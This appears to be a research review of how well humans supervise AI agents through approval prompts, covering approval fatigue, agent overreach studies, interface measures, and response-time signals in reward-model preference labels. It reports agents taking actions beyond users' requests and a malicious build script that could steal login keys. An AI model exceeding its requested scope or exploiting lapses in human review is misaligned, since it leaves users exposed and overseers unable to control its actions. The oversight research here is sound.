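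The fall from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts in the same time, so hasty testers may have been more common among those tested late. Suppose careful testers catch 40% of dangerous commands at any point and hasty ones catch none. If careful testers made up 42% of those tested early and 12% of those tested after 50 prompts, the catch rates would be about 17% and 5% even if nobody's attention faded. Auto mode's steady results suggest, however, that the later commands weren't harder to recognize.

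Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default for most of its individual and team subscribers. Its other evidence also favors auto mode but has similar gaps. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

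In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. It said that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backward for someone who already checks every action carefully.

People do much better in some other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. They spent 142 seconds per person on the decisions, or about 8 seconds per prompt.

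People who ignored the prompts could not have approved the two kinds of action at such different rates. Approval also varied with the request: 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were traveling. People may have meant some of their approvals of unrequested actions, since a traveler might be glad of the phone call.

| Study | How common bad actions were | Share of bad actions approved |
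|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts | 86% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 prompts | 40% |
| Wauters | About 34% of prompts | About a third |

This pattern fits the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. But the studies also differed in other ways. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and participants had just answered questions about what they wanted an assistant to do without asking. Wauters's players had threats to look for. Anthropic's experiment comes closer than either study to ordinary use, where a person may be reviewing their fortieth request of the afternoon.

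### Why do users reject more plans than commands?

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

Users may be focusing on the approvals that matter most. A plan can determine the next hour of work and is easy to correct early, while most individual commands matter much less.

The other explanation is that plans need changing more often than commands do. Suppose 38% of plans and 2% of commands need changing, and users catch all of these while wrongly rejecting 1% of the rest. They would then reject about 39% of plans and 3% of commands, despite being equally attentive to both. Users may also reject a reasonable plan to refine it. We can't tell from the rejection rates alone which explanation is right.

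*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that attention depends on the type of decision, because it covers two kinds of review by the same people. It surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance, so being careful with code was a poor predictor of being careful with commands.

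Developers may still have focused on the wrong thing. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so even a thorough code review may not reveal the damage.

Developers were somewhat more careful with riskier actions. About 21% often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, and 36% often let them use the internet or connected tools without it. But 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

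All of these answers are self-reports. The sample may also be more careful than developers in general, because the researchers discarded 251 responses completed in under 13 minutes. They chose that cutoff by fitting a mixture model, with fast and slow groups of respondents, to the completion times.

Developers also differ in how carefully they read requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

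Skimming can be enough if the developer looks at the right part. About 32% of respondents check the file named in a request, and 77% look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. A developer who sees at a glance that a command only touches a temporary folder may have all the information they need, but skimming fails when the danger is in the part they skip.

### Do experienced users stop paying attention?

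Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests users still see. An earlier figure was 93%, but the increase doesn't necessarily mean people became less careful, because the agent and its users may also have changed.

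Experienced users rely on automatic approval more often than new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work between one stop and the next.

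Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, someone who turns off approvals may be watching the agent more closely than someone who repeatedly clicks "yes". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasizes that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

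The number of interruptions is also a rough measure of vigilance. According to Anthropic's automated classification, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that runs without approvals also gives its user more opportunities to interrupt. Both trends are averages, so they don't show that the people who turned off approvals were the ones who interrupted.

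Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach. But it can't fully replace approval, because even an attentive user can't stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

### Prompts that nobody could judge

Some prompts don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. The researchers attributed 105 of the reports at least partly to failures of user approval. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A few involved both.

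In one such prompt, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file `setup.py` contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe how `cargo build`, which compiles a program, could run a malicious script hidden in a software package that the program depends on. The script could then steal the key the developer uses to log in to other computers. A developer could study the command `cargo build` for a minute and still not know about the script.

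With prompts like these, a slow approval is no better than a fast one unless the developer looks elsewhere for the missing information.

Poor information is a less likely explanation for Anthropic's result, because the company describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous and auto mode detected most of them.

The 290 reports can't show how common uninformative prompts are, because people rarely file a report when a command works. The 80 cases of automatic approval also don't show that users judged requests carelessly, because nobody judged the individual requests. Zhong and colleagues say that users turn prompts off partly because answering hundreds of them per session is a burden.

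### Browser warnings and insurance claims

People don't dismiss every security message. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million security warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They were much more likely to continue past warnings that the browser couldn't verify a website's identity, doing so for a third of these in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

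Malware warnings are rare and usually mean the browser has found a specific reason for concern, while identity warnings often appear on harmless sites whose owners set up their security certificates incorrectly. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of identity warning faster and more often than the rarer types, which fits the idea that repeated false alarms reduce attention. But clicking through a warning isn't always careless, because the user may recognize the site and know why the warning appeared.

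Approval prompts resemble the identity warnings more than the malware warnings. An agent asks for approval because of the type of command, usually without any sign that something is wrong. The 97% approval rate may therefore partly reflect what users have learned to expect from these prompts.

Sometimes an organization's procedure leaves almost no time for judgment. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests that Cigna wouldn't cover for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 denials.

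Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine tests, and that the review takes place after treatment, so patients aren't refused care.

If doctors signed 50 claims at once, they probably didn't look at most of them individually, so the average doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds. They may have been confident in the software's rule, but that is different from being confident about a particular patient's claim. The batch procedure could explain the speed without approval fatigue, because a fresh doctor using it could be just as fast.

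### Trusting the machine or not looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it adequately. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed some of its wrong recommendations even though other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

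Automation bias can lead to inattention, as when a developer trusts an agent so much that they stop reading its requests. But someone with automation bias may also read a request, notice a problem and trust the machine over their own judgment. For example, a developer might see that a command deletes a folder and approve it because the agent has been right all morning. A cutoff for reading time wouldn't catch this mistake, because the developer did read the command. Inattention can also occur without trust in the machine, since a bored reviewer may click "approve" with no opinion of the agent.

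To tell overreliance on a safety tool from inattention, a supervisor can try planting the same kinds of harmful action with and without the tool's "safe" label. A reviewer who catches 80% of them without the label but only 50% with it is trusting the tool too much. A reviewer who catches almost none in either case isn't looking or can't recognize the danger.

This is harder with approval prompts, because an agent's request implies that the agent thinks the action is appropriate. The supervisor could instead give developers a list of commands and ask them to sort the safe from the dangerous. Suppose a developer recognizes a dangerous command on the list but approves a similar one in a prompt. If the approval took less time than reading the command would, the developer can't have weighed it and then deferred to the agent. If it took longer, the developer may have deferred to the agent or may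 not have been paying attention.

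## Which measures make reviewers pay more attention?

A measure can slow reviewers down without making them more careful, so testing whether it improves attention requires evidence besides response time, such as how many bad items reviewers catch.

### Asking people to take care

*Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments with 913 to 3,046 people each. The survey timed answers to seven questions, such as how many overnight trips people had taken in two years. Except in a control group, anyone who answered in less than 350 milliseconds per word, or 3.5 seconds for a ten-word question, saw a message asking them to give the question enough thought and offering to let them go back.

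In the control groups, between 37% and 85% of people sped at least once. Among people who sped, the message cut the number of questions they sped on by 10% to 24%. Showing it once worked about as well as showing it every time. The message was as effective late in the questionnaire as early, and as effective in a second survey of the same people a month later.

The message had much less effect on the quality of answers. In the fourth experiment, people answered seven short problems about risk with known answers. In the message group, 22.6% of people got at least six right, compared with 22.0% in the control group. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 3 percentage points worse to 4 points better, so a large overall improvement is unlikely. Speeders who changed an answer were no more accurate than those who didn't.

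Conrad and colleagues did find an improvement, from 16.0% to 22.2%, among people with some college education but no bachelor's degree. They suggest that the problems were too hard for less educated people and too easy for graduates, so extra effort helped only the middle group. But only 34.3% of graduates in the control group got six right, so graduates also had plenty of room to improve. The middle group's result could be due to chance.

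Straightlining on later questions fell from 12.8% to 9.5% in the fourth experiment but didn't change reliably in the first three. On this evidence, many people who slowed down probably just waited longer. Some may have tried harder, since Zhang and Conrad later found that such messages led people to write longer answers to an open question. The messages also led people to give more socially desirable answers about marijuana use and exercise. A reviewer who feels watched might likewise choose the answer they think the supervisor wants. Some messages have no visible effect, as when Blatte and Schaffner showed people their own contradictory answers.

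Asking for a promise at the start may help too. In the fourth experiment, Conrad and colleagues asked half of the participants to commit to reading each question carefully, and 99% agreed. Those asked to commit sped on an average of 2.0 questions, compared with 2.4 for the others. Among graduates, 38.8% of those asked to commit got at least six answers correct, compared with 26.8% of the others, but there was no clear difference among less educated people. The experiment covered a single survey, so it can't show whether a promise would still matter after months of reviewing.

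### Making people wait

A forced delay keeps people from moving on until a minimum time has passed. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues tested this in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) with 293 parents, who read the privacy policy of a children's learning app, took a six-question quiz and decided whether to consent. Everyone had to scroll to the end of the policy.

Parents who saw the policy as plain text on one page spent a median of 10 seconds on it. Another version highlighted the key terms and split the policy into six pages, each of which stayed on screen for at least five seconds. Parents spent a median of 55 seconds on that version, although the forced delays added up to only 30. Most of them therefore did more than wait out the delays, though some of the extra time went into scrolling through the six pages.

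It is less clear that they understood more. Average quiz scores were 52% for the plain text and 63% for the six-page version, but the difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The highlighting could also explain part of the difference. A fairer test would compare versions that differ only in the page breaks and delays.

| Average score on the first quiz | One page, no delay | Six pages with delays |
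|---|---|---|
| Key terms highlighted | 54% | 63% |
| Key terms highlighted and explained | 54% | 52% |

The same change was associated with a higher score in one case and a slightly lower score in the other, but with about 50 people per version, either difference could be due to chance. The delays added little annoyance. Of the parents who saw the six highlighted pages, 24.5% called the process a burden, compared with 19.1% of those who saw the same text on one page.

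Better understanding might not have changed the parents' decisions. In the versions that let parents consent regardless of their score, 97.3% of those who got fewer than five questions right consented, as did 96.9% of those who got at least five right. Parents may have found the policy acceptable whether or not they remembered its details, but their consent was not evidence that they had understood it.

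### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In a commit-first interface, people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think by interrupting quick, habitual decisions.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at a photo of a meal and were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the simple designs, used for comparison, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In one forcing design, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

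When the AI identified the wrong ingredient, participants agreed with it 64% of the time with the simple designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but it was 49% among people who had no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so there is no sign that committing first works better than a delay. The 30-second wait may have helped because the photo was already on screen, so people could form their own view before the AI's suggestion appeared. A delay that starts after the suggestion appears wouldn't give them that chance.

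Overall accuracy in picking the ingredient hardly changed, at 56% with the simple designs and 57% with the forcing designs. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. People rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. That trade could still be worthwhile where approving bad advice would do serious harm.

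Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). Trust and willingness to use the system were slightly but not significantly lower. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most from the forcing designs, but they were also the group that clearly liked them less.

Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. The experiment therefore mostly shows how cognitive forcing affects people who were already paying attention. A careless reviewer could click any answer first and then switch to the AI's.

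In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Making them question a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance without adding to their mental load. But too much disruption, according to the paper, can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust. Training people to force themselves to think has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites a randomized trial in which such training reduced diagnostic errors among mental health professionals, and a study in which it made no difference for medical students.

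Commit-first designs suit moderators and raters whose software suggests a label. They also give the supervisor a record of what each reviewer thought before seeing the suggestion. They are harder to apply to approval prompts, because an agent's request already reveals its recommendation.

### Showing what an action would do

Some approval prompts fail because they leave out what the reviewer needs to know, as in the cases Zhong and colleagues collected. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that prompts in current products range from "Allow this action?" with no context to prompts that show the command and explain why it is risky.

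Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to have better information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, and only the earlier step shows that the request breaks the user's rule.

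The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
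| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the reviewer read in the last version that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but still had to judge whether this broke the user's rule.

Reviewers who saw more information were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones and more willing to reject requests. By the signal detection formulas, sensitivity ($d'$) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the stated consequence, and the criterion for rejecting fell from about 0.75 to 0.19.

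Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the facts at all. Stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either version.

Reviewers who saw the stated consequence decided about five seconds faster than those who saw the log, without approving more unsafe requests. A supervisor who judged the two prompts by time spent would wrongly prefer the log. But compared with the short description, the stated consequence doubled the time per decision and raised reviewers' workload ratings from 27 to 43 out of 100.

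The sessions were short and half of the requests were unsafe, so the benefit may shrink when people see hundreds of mostly harmless prompts. The statements in the user study were also always accurate, but in a separate test the software meant to produce them detected 89.2% of violations. A reviewer who comes to rely on the statements could approve the violations the software misses without checking.

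### Feedback, bonuses and breaks

Telling reviewers when they miss a planted check should help if they don't realize how much they are missing. The closest evidence is a visual search task by Becker and colleagues, in which planted targets with feedback helped people find more targets of the same kind.

Ma and colleagues studied feedback on reading. In three versions of their experiment, parents who got fewer than five questions right learned which ones they had missed, reviewed the policy and retook the same quiz. Of these 113 parents, 75 improved their score, but only 29 reached five correct answers. No comparison group retook the quiz without feedback, so the effect of the feedback is unknown. Some parents would have improved by luck, and knowing that an answer was wrong made the next guess easier. Even in the version with the best results, parents changed about a fifth of their correct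 answers to wrong ones.

Some evidence supports paying people for accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports two experiments in which people with access to AI advice gave more correct answers when money was at stake. In one of them, they also asked for the advice much less often and were more willing to say they didn't know. An oversight program could make use of that willingness by giving reviewers an "unsure" button.

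A bonus for overall accuracy would backfire on approval prompts by rewarding blanket approval. A bonus for each planted threat caught would work better, but it might have to be large. Suppose a reviewer on piecework earns $20 an hour, and reading an item properly takes ten extra seconds, or about 5.6 cents in lost earnings. If 3% of items are planted threats, and careful reading raises the catch rate from zero to 80%, the bonus must exceed about $2.30 per catch for the reviewer to earn more by reading carefully. Rejecting everything would earn the same bonus, so the supervisor would also have to deduct pay for rejecting harmless planted items.

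Breaks had little measurable benefit in the studies of Swedish nurses and airport screeners. Both jobs are more engaging than clicking "approve", so breaks might help more with approval prompts. Neither study tested rotating people between tasks. Rotation could relieve boredom, but reviewers wouldn't expect harmful items any more often if those items stayed just as rare.

### When reviewers learn the rule

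Response time is informative only while careless reviewers have no reason to hide their speed. Suppose again that 10% of judgments are careless, and that 80% of careless judgments and 15% of attentive ones are fast. The supervisor then announces a penalty for fast answers. Careless reviewers start delaying their answers on three quarters of the items they would have rushed, while attentive reviewers don't change their behavior.

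| | Fast judgments that are careless | Slow judgments that are careless |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 37% | 2.5% |
| After the penalty | 13% | 9.5% |

The number of fast judgments falls by 28%, but the total number of careless judgments does not change. Response time is now a poor indicator of which judgments are careless. About 87% of the penalties go to attentive reviewers, most of whom are probably just quick.

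A forced delay has a similar effect without any penalty, because nobody can answer before it ends. The experiments by Conrad, Ma and Buçinca and their colleagues can't show how common stalling would be, since none of them punished people for being fast. A paid reviewer whose job depends on the rule has a much stronger reason to stall than their participants did.

A slowdown on hard items is harder to fake, because a reviewer can't tell which items are hard without reading them. A supervisor could also exempt a random share of items from a forced delay, to see how quickly reviewers answer without it.

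Planted checks can lose their value too, because feedback helps reviewers learn to spot them. A supervisor who gives feedback therefore needs a steady supply of new checks.

### Comparing the measures

These experiments used different tasks and outcomes, so we can't rank their effects precisely. Giving reviewers the relevant facts has the best direct evidence for reducing wrong approvals of agents' actions, though that evidence comes from one small study. Asking people to slow down has been tested on far more people, but it mainly changes how long they take.

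| Measure | Measured effect | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message after a fast answer | 10–24% less speeding, no overall gain in accuracy | Very low, but people may feel watched | Strong for speed, weak for attention |
| Promise to take care | Speeding on 2.0 questions instead of 2.4; graduates more accurate | Very low | One experiment |
| Forced delay | More time spent, no consistent gain in understanding | Time; hides how fast people would have answered | One experiment with small groups |
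| Commit-first and similar designs | Agreement with wrong advice down from 64% to 48%, no overall gain in accuracy | More complex; more good advice rejected | One detailed experiment, one favorable later test of a different design |
| Facts and consequences in the prompt | Unsafe approvals down from 55% to 24% | Twice the time, more effort, slightly more false alarms | One study of 80 people; benefit of stating the consequence uncertain |
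| Feedback on mistakes | More rare targets found in visual search | New checks needed | Indirect |
| Bonus for accuracy | More correct answers when AI advice was available | Money; rewards blanket approval if badly designed | Two experiments, neither on oversight work |
| Breaks | No clear benefit | Working time | Indirect |
| Task rotation | None found | Training and switching time | None found |

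## Does response time improve preference labels for training models?

Several groups of machine learning researchers propose treating a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. If they are right, developers could learn more from each preference label just by recording how long it took. But a fast answer can also be careless, and it would then count as an especially strong preference.

### How labels become a reward model

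Developers often use preference labels to train a reward model, which gives each AI answer a score. They then train the AI itself to produce answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $u_A$ and $u_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

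Raters prefer A 88% of the time if the scores differ by 2, and 98% of the time if the difference is 4. But a typical dataset has only one label for each pair, and that label will probably be "A" in both cases. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that a reward model still learns something about how strong a preference is, because it tends to give similar answers similar scores. They describe this information as indirect and often weak.

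Preference strength matters when an AI has to weigh risks. Suppose it can give either a mediocre answer or a riskier one that is usually good but occasionally terrible. To choose between them, it needs a measure of how much worse the terrible answer is, not just a ranking of the three outcomes.

### Dividing choices by time

In the drift-diffusion model, a stronger preference means a higher drift, so the rater decides faster and more consistently. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The model then implies that

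$$\frac{r}{a} = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}},$$

where $r$ is the drift, or strength of preference, and $a$ is the boundary. When the boundary is 1, the strength is half the difference in Bradley–Terry scores.

The table shows the model's predictions for a boundary of 1. The last column compares how many labels a developer needs without and with response times to estimate the strength with the same precision.

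| Strength | Raters choosing the better answer | Mean decision time | Labels needed without times, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Response times help most when preferences are strong, because the choices then hardly vary. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, by Shen Li and colleagues, gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. A customer who skips one product instantly but hesitates before skipping another probably likes the second one more.

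Li and colleagues study a system that shows a person pairs of options and tries to find their favorite in a limited time. For each pair, it divides the average choice by the average response time, then combines the pairs using linear regression. To test it, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to people's real choices and response times in three datasets, then used the fitted models to simulate new ones. Using response times led to fewer wrong guesses about the favorite in all three. Because the simulated people followed the model exactly, the test can't show what happens when real people don't. Li and colleagues warn that crowd workers' attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable responses.

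### Pairs with only one label

A developer can't average choices and times for a pair that has only one label. Sawarni and colleagues therefore train a model to predict the average time for each pair. Simply dividing by the predicted time would carry any error in it into the reward model, so they also make a rough estimate of strength, for example from the choices alone. They then choose the final estimate $r$ to minimize the average of

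$$\left(Y-(T-t)\,r_0-r\,t\right)^2,$$

where $Y$ is the choice, $T$ is the actual time, $t$ is the predicted average time and $r_0$ is the rough estimate of strength.

For example, suppose the true strength is 1 and the true average time is 0.76, but the predicted time is 0.90 and the rough estimate of strength is 0.9. Dividing the average choice by the predicted time gives 0.85. The corrected method gives 0.98, because it uses the gap between the actual and predicted times to cancel most of the error.

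Sawarni and colleagues simulated every response time in their tests instead of timing people. Their most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. They took each image's quality score from an existing model, PickScore, and simulated both the choices and the response times from those scores. Their method, which uses response times as well as choices, recovered the scores more accurately than a method that used choices alone.

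The method also assumes that all raters have the same preferences and the same boundary. If boundaries differ, it overestimates the strength of hasty raters' preferences relative to those of careful raters. A hasty but attentive rater with a boundary of 0.695 would seem to have preferences 44% stronger than those of a careful rater with a boundary of 1, even if the two had identical preferences.

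Reading time causes a similar problem. If the total time includes three units of reading, preferences of strength 1 and 2 give ratios of 0.20 and 0.28, so a preference that is twice as strong looks only about 40% stronger. If the stronger preference is between longer answers that take six units to read, its ratio falls to 0.15 and it looks like the weaker preference. Li and colleagues found that including non-decision time did little harm, but they assumed it was constant for each person.

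### Using only the order of the times

ResponseRank, the method Kaufmann and colleagues propose, makes weaker assumptions. It groups labels by rater, and optionally by text length, then ranks each group from fastest to slowest. Within a group, it assumes only that faster choices reflect stronger preferences.

Suppose a group has two labels. Let $s_1$ be the reward model's score difference in favor of the chosen answer on the faster label, and $s_2$ the same difference on the slower one. Training tries to maximize

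$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

This is largest when both chosen answers score well above the rejected ones and the score difference is larger for the faster choice. For a group with only one label, the method is identical to Bradley–Terry.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this on simulated choices and response times from five groups that worked at different speeds. With 50 training comparisons generated by the drift-diffusion model, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for Bradley–Terry, which doesn't use response times. When the researchers ignored the groups and ranked all the times together, accuracy fell to 69.9%, which was worse than not using times at all.

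### A test on real labels

Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared AI answers to 5,323 prompts. Four people labeled each comparison, two of whom had a graduate degree in a relevant field. To imitate ordinary data collection, the researchers trained on one randomly chosen label per comparison. They grouped labels by rater and text length and ranked them in groups of at most two.

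They also tried ranking labels by other signs of strength, including whether the rater called the preference "clear" or "slight" and how much the four raters agreed. As a control, they ranked some labels in random order. The table shows average scores over 30 training runs on two versions of RewardBench, a separate test for reward models.

| How the labels were ranked | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
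|---|---|---|
| Not ranked (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| Response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Random order | 47.7 | 76.3 |
| Rater's stated strength | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| Agreement among raters | 55.6 | 80.0 |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both did worse than Bradley–Terry. On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, however, ranking by response time reached 72.4% accuracy and random ranking reached 72.2%, compared with 70.9% for Bradley–Terry. Nearly all of the gain from ranking by response time therefore came from the training method rather than the times.

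Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times were uninformative because they included more than the time spent choosing an answer. Raters also had to state how strong their preference was, judge the answers on several qualities and justify their choices. Someone with a clear preference might choose quickly and then write a long explanation.

This may be only part of the reason. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes a different task in which raters took 419 seconds to choose between two answers and 455 seconds when they also marked and explained good and bad passages. Most of the time went into reading and comparing long answers, so removing the extra questions would still have left about seven minutes per label, long enough to hide small differences in decision time.

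### Agreement as a measure of strength

Ranking by agreement beat Bradley–Terry by 3.0 points on RewardBench 2. Agreement is the votes for one answer minus the votes for the other, divided by the number of raters, where a clear preference counts as 1 vote and a slight one as 0.5. If two raters clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the agreement is $(2+0.5-0.5)/4=0.5$.

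Measuring agreement takes more labels than measuring response time. Ranking by agreement matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons, but each comparison needed four labels instead of one, so a developer would have to collect about 2.8 times as many labels to get the same result.

Raters can also disagree because they have strong but opposing preferences, or agree because they use the same shortcut. Stated preference strength is easier to collect because it comes from the same rater, but its gain of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance.

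### What careless clicks do to the estimates

Suppose attentive raters prefer A with strength 1, and 20% of the labels are random clicks that take 0.1 time units. For the attentive labels, the average choice and average time are both 0.76. Including the random clicks, the average choice is $0.8\times0.76=0.61$ and the average time is $0.8\times0.76+0.2\times0.1=0.63$. Dividing average choice by average time gives an estimated strength of 0.97, close to the true value of 1. Using choices alone gives an estimate of 0.71.

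The ratio works here because random clicks cancel out in the average choice and add almost nothing to the average time. Other kinds of careless clicks distort the ratio more.

| The careless 20% of labels | Strength from choices alone | Strength from choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Random and very fast | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Random, as slow as attentive choices | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Very fast, always for the better answer | 1.12 | 1.29 |
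| Very fast, always for the worse answer | 0.43 | 0.65 |

A rater who always clicks the longer answer will be in the third row for some pairs and the fourth row for others. The reward model will then overestimate how much people like longer answers. The ratio of choices to times can't detect this kind of bias.

Ranking single labels by speed is much more vulnerable to careless clicks, because errors don't cancel out within a group. If 20% of labels are careless, 32% of random groups of two will contain one careless label and one attentive one. The careless label will nearly always be faster, so ResponseRank will rank it as the stronger preference. If the click was random, that label will also favor the worse answer half the time.

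### When raters want different things

Raters can also disagree for good reasons. Suppose 60% of them prefer A with strength 1 and 40% prefer B with strength 2. About 54% of labels will favor A, but the average strength is $0.6\times1-0.4\times2=-0.2$, which favors B. Dividing the average choice by the average response time gives 0.11, which still favors A.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) solve this by converting each response time into a preference strength before averaging. If the drift-diffusion model holds and all raters share the same decision boundary, their method can recover the correct average even when each anonymous rater supplies only one label.

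But this makes fast careless clicks much more influential. With a boundary of 1, the formula treats a choice made in 0.1 time units as a preference of strength 9. In the earlier example with 20% careless labels and a true strength of 1, random clicks would lower the average estimate to 0.80. If the careless clicks always favored the better answer, the estimate would rise to 2.6. These figures assume that the developer knows the boundary. The method normally estimates the boundary from the data, relying heavily on the fastest answers, so careless clicks would distort that estimate too.

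Echenique and colleagues tested the method on real response times from 98 people, who made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and $10 later. They used it to estimate how much people cared on average about the amount and the delay. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement was small because choices alone already gave a close match.

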